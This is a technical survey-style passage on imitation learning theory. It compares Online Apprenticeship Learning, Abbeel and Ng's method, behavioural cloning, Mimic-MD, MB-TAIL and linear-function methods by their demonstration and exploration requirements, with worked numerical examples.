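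The proof makes the demonstration term larger than necessary. The worst cost can be chosen separately at each step, and the N trajectories provide N independent observations of the expert at that step. A standard inequality bounds the error in the observed frequencies of the SA state-action pairs by about $\sqrt{SA/N}$. Adding H such errors gives $\sqrt{H^2SA/N}$ instead of $\sqrt{H^3SA/N}$, which reduces the number of trajectories required from 80,000 to 8,000. If the expert is deterministic, it uses at most S pairs at each step, and 2,000 trajectories are enough. These figures are still far above the ten or so trajectories that experiments commonly use.

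The interaction term in OAL's bound and the main term in RLE's are both on the order of $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. RLE explores to describe the whole feasible set, and its guarantee covers only the final result, while OAL's also covers every episode during learning.

This makes a difference even compared with the best reward-free methods, which need $H$ times fewer episodes. Suppose a learner explores for $n$ episodes, ignoring the expert, and then plays the policy whose estimated occupancy measure is closest to the demonstrations. Exploration adds at most $Hn$ to the regret, and each later episode adds about $\sqrt{H^3S^2A/n}$. The sum of these two contributions is smallest when $n$ is proportional to $K^{2/3}$, and it then also grows as $K^{2/3}$. In the example, the interaction part of the regret after 16 million episodes is about 30 million, compared with 16 million for OAL. After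 1.6 billion episodes, it is four times as high as OAL's.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves these rates from $1/\sqrt K$ and $1/\sqrt N$ to $1/K$ and $1/N$ in a version of the game that penalises extreme costs and policies.

### Why practice cannot replace demonstrations

By playing more episodes, the learner finds out where its own actions lead, but it learns nothing new about what the expert does. Suppose an expert takes the risky path 10% of the time, but 13 of its 100 recorded trajectories take it. A learner that matches the recording exactly also takes the risky path 13% of the time. Each step is then off by 0.03, which adds 0.06 to the regret in every episode. After a million episodes the regret is 60,000, however well the learner knows the environment, because only more demonstrations can correct the 13% estimate.

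Li, Zhou and Zhang prove a general version of this limit. If rewards add up to at most 1 per episode, in the hardest environments every imitation method, even an interactive one, needs at least on the order of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of the total reward. The bound in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also has an expert-data term that grows linearly with the number of episodes.

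Shani and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe their error term as independent of the algorithm, because it depends on their choice to estimate the expert's occupancy measure by counting. If the expert always takes the risky path and 13 of its 100 walks reach the treasure, counting gives 13%. A learner that has found through its own practice that $p=0.1$ can conclude that the expert reaches the treasure 10% of the time. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) points out that a learner that knows the dynamics can also do better in states missing from the demonstrations and can recover after a wrong action. Practice can therefore help a learner make better use of a fixed set of demonstrations.

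### From low regret to a policy

A regret bound covers a sequence of K policies, but a user usually wants one policy at the end. The standard solution is to pick one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. The occupancy measure of this mixture is the average of the individual ones, so

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\Big\langle c,\;\frac1K\sum_k d^k-d^E\Big\rangle=\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(K)}{K}.$$

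The mixture's worst-case shortfall equals the average regret, so if the true cost is in the class, the mixture's shortfall under that cost is at most the average regret. In the example with 16 million episodes and 80,000 demonstrations, the mixture's cost is within about 2 of the expert's.

Storing all these policies would take about 13 billion numbers. The learner can instead keep a running total of the estimated occupancy measures, which has only HSA = 800 entries, and choose each action in proportion to its share of the total for that state and step. This single policy visits every pair as often as the mixture does if the occupancy measures are exact, but using estimates adds some error. Averaging the action probabilities directly would not work, because a policy that rarely reaches a state should have little influence on the action chosen there.

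The last policy $\pi_K$ has no such guarantee. At least one of the K policies must be as good as the mixture under the true cost, but the learner cannot tell which without knowing that cost. Abbeel and Ng suggest asking a person to test the candidates, and show that testing k + 1 of them is enough.

### Low regret does not identify the reward

Apprenticeship regret is defined without reference to the true cost and depends only on the occupancy measures, so the copier on the safe path had no regret even though it learned nothing about the treasure. Abbeel and Ng likewise note that their method may never recover the expert's reward and that its guarantee doesn't require it to.

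The cost functions that OAL produces show only where the learner's behaviour has differed from the expert's, so they are not estimates of what the expert dislikes. After one episode on the two paths, the treasure had a cost of 0.51 and item C a cost of 0.4, although the treasure is worth five times as much. If someone repaired the risky path, a planner using these costs would still avoid it.

The average of all the costs is a little more informative. When both players have low average regret and there are enough demonstrations, no policy can do much better than the expert under this average cost, so the average cost scores close to zero on the measure used by Lazzati and colleagues. However, a constant cost also scores zero, as does the zero reward.

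### The comparison with GAIL

Shani and colleagues also built a neural-network version of OAL and compared it with Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) on MuJoCo, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. GAIL trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and uses its output as the cost. The neural version of OAL instead trains a network to maximise the difference in total cost between learner and expert. A simpler version uses costs that are linear in the state's features.

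Given 10 expert trajectories, both versions of OAL outperformed GAIL on average over five runs, and the linear version did almost as well as the neural one. These results held with two methods for updating the policy. The paper's introduction more cautiously calls OAL comparable to GAIL. Part of the gap on Humanoid, the hardest task, may be due to the small budget, since Ho and Ermon had given GAIL more demonstrations and more training on that task.

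These results are now mainly of historical interest. In Li, Zhou and Zhang's 2025 experiments on Humanoid, GAIL scored about 1,600 and their own method scored about 5,800, close to the expert's 5,900.

The experiments also leave the theorem largely untested, because the neural version of OAL has no optimism bonus. Shani and colleagues tested the bonus only in small tabular environments, where it lowered the regret.

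## Does a learner that only imitates need to explore?

The optimism bonus in Online Apprenticeship Learning (OAL) seems odd for a learner that only aims to do as well as the expert, because the expert has already shown it where to go. Researchers have disagreed since 2005 about whether an imitator needs to explore.

### The case against exploring

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, object to exploration on practical grounds. The exploration algorithms of the time steered the learner towards whatever it knew least about, which can crash an autonomous helicopter. Abbeel and Ng's own first crash happened during exploration by a human pilot, who moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

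Their learner knows the reward function but not the dynamics, and it has a teacher who need not be optimal.

1. The teacher performs the task $N_T$ times. The learner records the trajectories and the teacher's average total reward.
2. The learner estimates the dynamics from all trajectories recorded so far.
3. It computes a nearly optimal policy for the estimated dynamics.
4. It runs this policy $k$ times in the real environment and records what happens.
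5. If the policy's average reward is at least the teacher's minus $\varepsilon/2$, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the new data.

Nothing here rewards novelty. The proof that it works rests on a simulation lemma. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ has probability at least $1-\eta$ of staying, for a whole episode, among state-action pairs where $\hat P$ is within total variation distance $\xi$ of $P$. Then

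$$|V^\pi(\hat P)-V^\pi(P)|\le H^2R_{\max}\,\xi+HR_{\max}\,\eta.$$

With enough demonstrations, the estimated dynamics give nearly the right value for the teacher's policy. The planner could have chosen that policy, so the policy it chose must look about as good under the estimated dynamics. If the chosen policy does much worse in the real environment, the estimated dynamics overstated its value. By the lemma, it must then reach a poorly modelled state-action pair with probability at least $\varepsilon/(16HR_{\max})$ per episode, and those visits supply the missing data. Each pair needs only a limited number of visits, so the failures eventually stop.

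The learner corrects its overestimates by acting on them. It may never correct an underestimate of some alternative, but it only needs to match the teacher. In the two-path example, suppose C is worth 1, T is worth 5, $p=0.1$, and the teacher takes the safe path. A learner whose initial estimate of $p$ is 0.5 will take the risky path until its estimate drops below 0.2, then return to the safe one. A learner whose estimate is 0 never tries the risky path and does as well as the teacher.

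Abbeel and Ng prove a similar result for continuous systems in which the next state is a linear function of known features of the current state, plus the control input and noise. They also note that bad demonstrations are enough if they pass through the right parts of the state space, because the initial model only has to be accurate for one good policy.

### How much data the argument needs

The proof requires on the order of $H^5R_{\max}^3S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ demonstrations and allows about as many rounds of planning and testing. Each round takes on the order of $H^2R_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to measure the policy's performance, so the total number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^5$. Based on these two rates, Shani and colleagues argue in reply that the guarantee holds only where expert data is abundant, and that even there it takes far more interaction than OAL.

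In the earlier example with $H=10$, $S=20$, $A=4$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the demonstrations alone number 3.2 billion, before multiplying by a constant of 4,096 and a logarithm. The demonstration term in OAL's bound gives 80,000 on the same basis.

The $1/\varepsilon^5$ rate is too pessimistic, though, because the proof counts at most one useful visit per round, even though all $k$ episodes in a round have the same chance of reaching a poorly modelled pair. Counting all of them gives a total of order $1/\varepsilon^3$. Shani and colleagues equate $1/\varepsilon^5$ interactions with a regret of roughly $K^{4/5}$. Using the better count and assigning the maximum regret to every failed episode gives a regret of order $K^{3/4}$, which is still worse than OAL's $\sqrt K$.

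### When demonstrations are scarce

The argument breaks down if the learner underestimates the value of the teacher's policy. Let C be worth 1 and T worth 20, with $p=0.1$, so the risky path is worth 2 on average and the teacher takes it. There is a 35% chance that the teacher never reaches T in ten demonstrations. The learner then estimates $p=0$, takes the safe path and collects 1. Because the teacher's recorded average is 0, the learner passes its test and stops, though it earns half the teacher's true average. An optimism bonus would have made it try the risky path until it reached T. With 100 demonstrations, the chance that the estimate falls below the break-even point of 5% is about 2%.

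Shani and colleagues tested whether the bonus is needed in a chain of 32 steps with two states at each step. In the good state, one action usually keeps the agent there but has a small probability of sending it to the bad state, and the other always leads to the bad state, which has no exit. The expert always chooses the first action. They ran OAL for 10,000 episodes with and without the bonus, using different numbers of expert trajectories, and averaged the results over 400 random seeds.

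The bonus lowered the regret for every number of trajectories and every slip probability tested. It still helped when the learner began with a model of the dynamics estimated from the expert's trajectories, but how much it helped depended on the slip probability. Starting from the expert's trajectories improved performance almost as much as the bonus did when slips were rare, but helped little when they were common.

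The reason is how well the demonstrations cover the good state. With a slip probability of 0.01, the expert is still in that state at the last step in 73% of its trajectories. With 0.1, this falls to 4%, so only about four in a hundred demonstrations end there. The experiment therefore supports Abbeel and Ng when demonstrations cover the states that matter, and Shani and colleagues when they don't.

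The regret levelled off as the number of demonstrations $N$ grew. The remaining regret must come from learning the dynamics, because the demonstration term in Shani and colleagues' bound vanishes as $N$ grows. They attribute the remaining regret to that term instead.

However, the experiment compares OAL only with other versions of itself. The expert in the chain always plays the same action. A learner that copied the expert and assumed that its policy doesn't change from step to step would have no regret after one trajectory that passes through both states. So the result shows that OAL benefits from a bonus, but it doesn't show that imitators in general need to explore.

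Their other tabular experiment does include behavioural cloning. Each episode starts in one of 50 states at random, and the expert always moves to the same final state. The cloner acts at random in any start state missing from the demonstrations. Ten demonstrations leave out 82% of the start states, and 200 leave out about 2%. A version of OAL that starts from the cloned policy did much better with few demonstrations, because it could learn which action leads to the expert's destination. The difference almost disappeared once the demonstrations covered most start states.

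### What copying alone can achieve

The standard objection to cloning is compounding error. Suppose a cloner chooses a wrong action with probability 0.001 at each of 100 steps, and each correct step earns a reward of 1. If it can recover immediately from a mistake, it loses about 0.1 per episode. If it earns nothing for the rest of the episode after one mistake, it loses about 4.9. In general, a per-step error of $e$ can cause a loss of up to order $H^2e$ in an episode of $H$ steps.

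If the expert is deterministic, cloning falls short by at most $SH^2/N$ on average. Suppose the expert visits a state at some step with probability $q$. Then $N$ demonstrations miss it at that step with probability $(1-q)^N$, and the product $q(1-q)^N$ is less than $1/N$. Summing over all $SH$ combinations of state and step bounds the expected chance of meeting an uncovered state during an episode by $SH/N$. Each such episode loses at most $H$ in return, which gives the bound.

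*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that this rate is the best possible in the worst case, even for a learner that plays $N$ episodes itself and queries the expert in every state it visits. Those episodes provide no data on what the expert would do, or where the learner's actions lead, in states they never reach.

A learner that knows the dynamics can beat this rate. The algorithm Mimic-MD copies a deterministic expert exactly in the states the demonstrations cover. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that bring its overall behaviour as close as possible to the expert's. Its shortfall is at most of order $SH^{3/2}/N$, and no method that knows the dynamics can guarantee a shortfall below order $SH/N$. So perfect knowledge of the dynamics reduces the number of demonstrations needed by a factor between $\sqrt H$ and $H$. For experts that choose at random, the paper proves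 no such improvement.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that even this advantage depends on what the learner assumes about the expert. Their cloner picks, from a class $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the one under which the recorded actions are most probable. If the class contains the expert's policy, the expert is deterministic, and the total reward of an episode is at most $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the shortfall after $N$ demonstrations is at most

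$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The proof compares whole episodes. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same along the learner's path as along the expert's, which the learner was trained on. In an episode with a disagreement, the learner loses at most $R$ in reward, however many more mistakes it makes.

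The shortfall can still depend on the horizon through the size of the policy class. If the expert's policy may change from step to step, $\log|\Pi|$ is $HS\log A$, and with $R=H$ the shortfall again grows as $H^2$. If the same policy applies at every step, $\log|\Pi|$ is only $S\log A$, and the shortfall grows in proportion to $H$. In the running example with $\delta=0.1$, reaching an error of 1 takes about 22,000 demonstrations if the policy may change and 2,500 if it stays the same, including the bound's constants. Neural networks usually use the same parameters at every step, so the second case is closer to practice.

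The table compares these rates with those of the two learners in the dispute, for rewards of at most 1 per step. It omits constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds for cloning and Mimic-MD assume a deterministic expert.

| Learner | Expert trajectories | Example, $\varepsilon=1$ | Example, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Knowledge of the dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, policy changes by step | $SH^2/\varepsilon$ | 2,000 | 20,000 | None |
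| Cloning, one policy for all steps | $SH/\varepsilon$ | 200 | 2,000 | None |
| Mimic-MD | $SH^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ | 630 | 6,300 | Exact |
| OAL | $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ | 80,000 | 8 million | Learned by exploring |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | $H^5S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ | 3.2 billion | 3.2 trillion | Learned without exploring |

By these bounds, the methods on both sides of the dispute need more demonstrations than cloning, which never interacts with the environment. With a deterministic expert and $\varepsilon=0.1$, cloning needs a tenth as many demonstrations as OAL, even using OAL's sharper count of $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$. These are upper bounds, so part of the difference may come from the proofs rather than the methods. But OAL's theorem doesn't show that exploring makes up for a shortage of demonstrations.

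### Where cloning falls short

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. With the total reward held constant, longer episodes didn't noticeably increase the cloner's regret. But regret grew with length on a task of closing brackets in the right order. They attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

In all these tests, the cloner used the same network architecture as the expert, so it could in principle reproduce the expert exactly. A robot that learns from a human may not be able to do this. If even the best policy the learner can represent disagrees with the expert in a fraction $e$ of steps, the guarantee for ordinary cloning contains a term of order $RHe$, which is tight in general. For an episode of $H=100$ steps with a reward of at most 1 each, $R=100$, so $e=0.01$ makes that term 100, the maximum total reward.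 Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction would help in this case.

For a stochastic expert, the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$ instead of $1/N$.

Foster and colleagues also construct an environment where deliberate exploration helps a lot. Two candidate experts behave so similarly that cloning has an expected shortfall of order $H/N$ after $N$ demonstrations. A separate state, which the expert never visits, reveals which candidate is the real one. An interactive learner that seeks out this state can match the expert exactly, with probability $1-\delta$, after about $\log(1/\delta)$ episodes. A learner that asks the expert for advice only along its usual path has the same problem as the cloner. Foster and colleagues concede that the example is contrived, but it shows that exploration can reveal something about the expert as well as the dynamics if the learner can get that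 information in a state the expert avoids.

### Exploring close to the expert

Recent experimental work favours a restricted kind of exploration. In *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the learner trains two policies inside a learned model of the environment. The main policy avoids states where several versions of the model make different predictions. A separate explorer seeks out those states, but its bonus also depends on how well the main policy could return from them to expert-like behaviour, as estimated by a short simulation in the model. The explorer controls 150 steps of a 500-step episode. Only the main policy is used after training.

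CMIL, an earlier method, trains its main policy in the same cautious way but has no explorer, which makes it the most informative comparison. The comparison covers eight simulated tasks. The explorer raised the success rate from 41% to 100% in a maze and from 30% to 70% at closing a tap, and it raised a running robot's average score from 421 to 594. The gains were small on three other tasks. On one task both methods succeeded every time, and on the last the explorer lowered the success rate from 75% to 70%.

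These are averages over only three random seeds, and some look noisy. The tap-closing policy, for example, succeeded more often with a delay in its controls (85%) than without one.

Chen and colleagues also removed the recoverability condition, so that the explorer sought uncertainty for its own sake. Early learning did not suffer, but later performance got worse, most clearly for the running robot and in the maze. The theory of cloning would suggest this result, because an imitator mostly needs to know the dynamics in places a small mistake could take it, and an explorer that seeks novelty in general spends much of its time elsewhere.

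*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* combines an optimism bonus with a curiosity reward for leaving the demonstrated trajectories, and reports scores above the expert's on Atari and MuJoCo tasks. Its aim differs from pure imitation, because a learner that only has to match the expert has no reason to leave the expert's path deliberately. Without access to the true reward, a learner can use curiosity to improve on the expert only where novelty and reward coincide.

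### When the demonstrations show no actions

A video of someone performing a task may show every state they pass through but not the controls they used. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) study this problem in *MobILE*. A cloner has no actions to copy from such a video. Swapping the labels of the safe and risky actions would not change recordings that show only states, so a learner that never acts can only guess which action is which.

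Suppose an expert passes through ten states, and in each one only one of four actions leads to the next state on its path. A learner that picks actions at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing the path in any episode. If it instead tries the actions one by one in each state and keeps the one that leads to the expert's next state, it fails at most 30 times.

When outcomes are random, trying each action once is not enough. If the expert reached the treasure in 10% of its recorded episodes, a learner that walks the correct path ten times still has a 35% chance of never reaching the treasure. It might then wrongly conclude that the expert took a different path. Kidambi and colleagues therefore add optimism to a method that matches the expert's distribution of states, so the learner returns to actions it has not tried often enough. They prove this is efficient in environments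 whose dynamics have limited structural complexity.

Missing actions may also increase the number of demonstrations needed. *Toward the Fundamental Limits* cites a bound of order $\sqrt{SAH^5/N}$ for FAIL, an earlier algorithm for state-only demonstrations. Under this bound, the running example needs 8 million demonstrations to reach an error of 1, compared with 2,000 for cloning with visible actions. The settings differ slightly because the FAIL bound assumes that rewards depend only on the state.

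### Starting from the expert's states

Some simulators can restore a saved state, so a learner can begin an episode wherever the expert has been. This removes much of the need to explore, although it provides less than a generative model because the learner can start only from states in the demonstrations. In the chain with a slip probability of 0.1, the learner needs about 26 episodes from the start to observe the good state once at the last step, but only one episode from a saved state.

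Resetting the learner to saved states can reduce the number of attempts exponentially when it finds out how it did only at the end. With four actions at each of ten steps and a new state after every action, there are more than a million possible final states, and a learner that always starts from the first step may have to search through most of them. With saved states, it can work backwards. It tries the four actions at the expert's last decision, then moves one decision earlier and tries four more, following the choices it has already made from there on, so it needs only forty attempts. Swamy and colleagues used resets of this kind in 2023 to speed up imitation by inverse reinforcement learning.

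A learner trained this way practises each decision only in states the expert visited. A mistake can take it to other states, so compounding error can return. Resets are also rarely possible outside a simulator. For example, nobody can put a car back into the middle of an overtaking manoeuvre.

### When exploration pays

If demonstrations show the expert's actions, exploration is worthwhile when they miss states that the learner is likely to reach and practice is much easier to get than demonstrations. The rates above give a rough idea of how much practice is needed. With $H=10$, $S=20$, $A=4$ and $\varepsilon=1$, Mimic-MD needs about 1,400 fewer demonstrations than cloning. Learning the dynamics by reward-free exploration takes on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or 1.6 million. Saving one demonstration takes about 1,200 episodes of practice, or about 12,000 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.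 That may be worthwhile in a simulator when the expert is a surgeon, but not on a real helicopter.

Exploring to reduce the number of demonstrations is less worthwhile if one policy applies at every step and the learner can represent it, because cloning then needs far fewer demonstrations. It is more worthwhile if the learner can stay close to the expert's path while exploring, since the 1.6 million episodes are for learning dynamics accurately enough for every reward and every policy, most of which an imitator will never use. If the demonstrations omit the actions, the learner has to explore however many episodes that takes, unless it already knows the dynamics.

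## How much expert data and interaction do newer imitation methods need?

An imitator in an unknown environment can learn from the expert's trajectories and from its own episodes. For a deterministic expert in the running example ($H=10$, $S=20$, $A=4$) at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bounds for Online Apprenticeship Learning (OAL) come to 200,000 trajectories and 1.6 billion episodes, compared with 20,000 trajectories and no episodes for behavioural cloning. Newer methods are designed to reduce both requirements.

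### Exploring first and imitating later

*Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents MB-TAIL (model-based transition-aware adversarial imitation learning), a three-stage algorithm that separates two jobs OAL does at the same time.

1. The learner runs RF-Express, the reward-free exploration algorithm of Ménard and colleagues, and estimates the dynamics.
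2. It estimates the expert's occupancy measure.
3. It looks for the policy whose occupancy measure, under the estimated dynamics, comes closest to the expert's. It plays much the same game as OAL between a policy and a reward, but inside the model, so this stage uses no episodes.

Reward-free exploration suits this purpose because its guarantee covers every reward. If the reward is 1 wherever the model overstates a policy's visits and −1 wherever it understates them, the error in the policy's value equals the total error in its occupancy measure. A model that is accurate for all rewards is therefore accurate for all occupancy measures. The final policy falls short of the expert by at most twice the exploration error, plus twice the error about the expert, plus any error from the third stage. The same argument works for any imitation method that matches occupancy measures under known dynamics.

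Exploration takes on the order of $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is $H$ times fewer than OAL needs, because RF-Express treats variance more sharply. However, the guarantee covers only the final policy, as it does for any learner that explores first. The rate is optimal for reward-free exploration but may not be for imitation.

### Estimating where the expert goes

OAL estimates the expert's occupancy measure by counting visits in the demonstrations. Some of the error in these counts comes from randomness in the environment. MB-TAIL, which assumes a deterministic expert, removes that part of the error by interacting with the environment.

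1. It splits the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. It clones the expert from the first half. In any state that this half covers, the clone's action is exactly the expert's.
3. It plays $n'$ episodes with the clone.
4. For each pair and step, it counts the share of these practice episodes that arrive there without ever having left the covered states.
5. It counts the share of demonstrations in the second half that arrive there after leaving the covered states at least once, or by leaving them at that step.
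6. It adds the two shares.

The clone and the expert behave identically while an episode stays in covered states, so practice episodes there are as good as extra demonstrations. Once an episode leaves those states, the clone has no expert actions to copy, and only real demonstrations from the second half of the dataset can help. The first half defines which states are covered, so none of its demonstrations leave them.

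Suppose the expert in the two-path example always takes the risky path, with $p=0.1$, and provides 100 demonstrations. Counting the demonstrations that reach the treasure estimates their share with a standard error of 0.03. MB-TAIL clones the risky action from 50 demonstrations and then walks the path itself. After 10,000 walks, the standard error is 0.003, without any further demonstrations. There is a 0.5% chance that none of the first 50 demonstrations reached the treasure. In that case the treasure is an uncovered state, and MB-TAIL estimates its share from the other 50 demonstrations.

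A short calculation shows how many demonstrations this takes. With $m$ demonstrations, an expert episode leaves the covered states with probability of order $q=SH/m$, by the same argument as for cloning. At each step, the second half has to estimate the shares of up to $S$ pairs that together have probability at most $q$. The total error of such an estimate is of order $\sqrt{Sq/m}$, which is small because $q$ is small. Putting in $q$ and adding up $H$ steps gives

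$$H\sqrt{\frac{S}{m}\cdot\frac{SH}{m}}=\frac{SH^{3/2}}{m}.$$

The learner therefore needs on the order of $SH^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. The practice episodes with the clone contribute an error of $H\sqrt{S/n'}$, so $H^2S/\varepsilon^2$ of them are enough. In the running example at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the learner needs 6,300 demonstrations, 200,000 practice episodes and 160 million episodes of reward-free exploration.

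This is the demonstration rate that Mimic-MD, the algorithm in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, reaches with exact knowledge of the dynamics. Xu, Li and colleagues call it minimax optimal, citing a lower bound of order $H^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ that holds even for known dynamics. That bound matches the rate in $H$ and $\varepsilon$ but lacks the factor of $S$. The older lower bound of $SH/\varepsilon$ includes $S$ but is missing a factor of $\sqrt H$, so the remaining gap is at most $\sqrt H$, about 3 in the example.

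Xu, Li and colleagues compared MB-TAIL with OAL on Reset Cliff, a small environment that is hard for imitators, using 100 demonstrations and up to 2,000 episodes. MB-TAIL had a smaller shortfall than OAL for the same number of episodes. After 500 episodes it also outperformed two older methods that estimate the dynamics from demonstrations alone. The converted bound for one of these, by Syed and Schapire, contains a term of $H^6S^3A/\varepsilon^3$ demonstrations, which is 32 billion in the running example even at $\varepsilon=1$.

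### Linear features and exploration assumptions

All these rates grow with the number of states, but grouping similar states can reduce this dependence. If the states in each group have the same rewards, expert action and probabilities of moving to each group, MB-TAIL's bounds hold with the number of groups in place of $S$. Linear features are another way to share experience between states.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, study environments whose dynamics are an unknown weighted combination of $d$ known components. Their optimistic algorithm, OGAP, has a regret of order

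$$H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt K+\frac{H^{3/2}d\,K}{\sqrt N}$$

after $K$ episodes with $N$ demonstrations. Dividing by $K$ and setting each term to $\varepsilon$ gives $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. The paper, whose conference version is *Learning from Demonstration*, also covers a learner that cannot practise but has a second dataset of transitions. That learner uses pessimism in place of optimism.

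OGAP explores with a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$, the regression uncertainty already familiar from linear MDPs, where $\Lambda$ summarises past visits. The alternative to a bonus is an exploration assumption. A common one requires that the policies in question satisfy

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[\phi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)^\top\big]\Big)\ge\lambda>0.$$

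The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ measures how well the policy covers its worst-covered direction in feature space. If it is at least $\lambda$, the uncertainty about every pair after $n$ samples is at most about $1/\sqrt{n\lambda}$, whatever the learner does. The learner needs no exploration strategy, but its sample complexity contains a power of $1/\lambda$.

If each of the five state-action pairs in the two-path example has its own feature, the assumption fails for the policy that the learner should imitate. That policy always takes the safe path and never visits the risky one, so its $\lambda$ is 0. A policy that takes the risky path once in a hundred episodes reaches the treasure once in a thousand, so its $\lambda$ is at most 0.001.

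Optimism makes the assumption unnecessary for two reasons. First, if the bonuses make every value estimate at least as high as the truth, the learner's shortfall in an episode is at most about twice the bonuses along its own path. Pairs that it doesn't visit add nothing. Second, the bonuses along its path cannot stay large. A visit to a pair with uncertainty $u$ multiplies the determinant of $\Lambda$ by $1+u^2$. If features have length at most 1, this determinant is at most $(1+T/d)^d$ after $T$ visits. It follows that

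$$\sum_{t=1}^T u_t^2\le 2d\log(1+T/d),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^T u_t\le\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)}.$$

With $d=10$ and a million visits, the average uncertainty is at most 0.015. The bound contains no eigenvalue because there are only $d$ directions in which the learner can encounter something new.

*Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) applies this approach to imitation with discounted rewards. Li, Zhou and Zhang give the method's rates for episodes of fixed length as $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations and $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. It uses $Hd$ times fewer demonstrations than OGAP and the same number of episodes, although the two linear models differ.

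For linear rewards, $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations are enough because the learner only has to estimate the expert's average feature vector at each step. If features have length at most 1, the average of $N$ of them is off by about $1/\sqrt N$. If the reward weights have length $\sqrt d$, the resulting error in reward is $\sqrt{d/N}$ per step, or $H\sqrt{d/N}$ over $H$ steps.

### Optimism without a fixed horizon

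Discounted problems are harder for optimistic methods. Each update builds on the previous value estimate, including its bonuses, so the estimates can grow without limit. Clipping them at the highest possible value prevents this, but acting on clipped estimates requires the whole history of parameters and bonuses. Clipping also enlarges the class of value functions that the proof must cover.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, replace clipping with an imaginary "heaven" state that pays the maximum reward forever. In its calculations, the learner assumes that a pair leads to heaven with probability $p^+$, which is close to 1 for poorly known pairs and close to 0 for well-known ones. The updated value is

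$$(1-p^+)\big(\text{reward}+\text{bonus}+\gamma\cdot\text{estimated next value}\big)+p^+\,\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, so heaven is worth 10. If a poorly known state-action pair has $p^+=0.95$ and its unadjusted estimate has grown to 30, the updated value is $0.05\times30+0.95\times10=11$. The pair still looks attractive, but its value no longer explodes. The learner recomputes its bonuses only when the determinant of $\Lambda$ has doubled. A $d$-dimensional vector and a $d\times d$ matrix fully describe its policy.

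The regret bound holds even if an adversary changes the reward after every episode, so Moulin and colleagues can let a second learner choose the rewards, as in OAL. Their imitator sees only the reward features of randomly sampled points on the expert's path, not the expert's actions. If these features depend on the state alone, the problem resembles learning from video. With $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, the theorem requires on the order of $W^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ expert samples and $d^3H^{9/2}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $W$ bounds the length of the reward's weight vector. Moulin and colleagues describe this as the first bound in their setting to scale as $1/\varepsilon^2$ in both expert samples and episodes. The number of expert samples can still grow with the number of features, because $W$ can. With one feature per state-action pair and rewards up to 1, $W^2$ can be as large as $SA$.

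They also prove that every method needs at least about $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$ interactions, even with unlimited expert data, because the expert's actions are hidden. The number of episodes their method uses is optimal in $\varepsilon$ but exceeds this lower bound by a factor of $d^2H^{5/2}$. The number of expert samples it uses matches another lower bound they prove.

### General function classes

Neural networks don't fit any of these settings. In *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume only that the learner has classes of candidate rewards and candidate Q-functions. Their algorithm, OPT-AIL, alternates between two steps.

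The first step picks a reward that separates the learner's past behaviour from the expert's, using a method with low regret. The second picks a Q-function for that reward by minimising

$$\text{Bellman error on all past data}\;-\;\lambda\max_a Q_1(s_1,a),$$

and the learner then acts greedily. The Bellman error measures how badly a Q-function violates the Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. The term with $\lambda$ favours Q-functions that promise a high value from the start, which is the algorithm's only exploration device.

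The optimism term, which favors high value estimates with weight $\lambda$, works like an exploration bonus but doesn't require visit counts. Suppose the risky path looks best and the learner has taken it $n$ times. Raising the path's estimated value by $x$ above the average of the data adds $nx^2$ to the squared error and $\lambda x$ to the optimism term. The best trade-off is $x=\lambda/(2n)$, so the extra optimism shrinks as data accumulate. With $\lambda=20$, it is 1 after ten walks and 0.1 after a hundred.

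OPT-AIL needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^2\log\mathcal N_R}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{demonstrations and}\quad\frac{H^4d_{\rm GEC}\log(\mathcal N_Q\,\mathcal N_R)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

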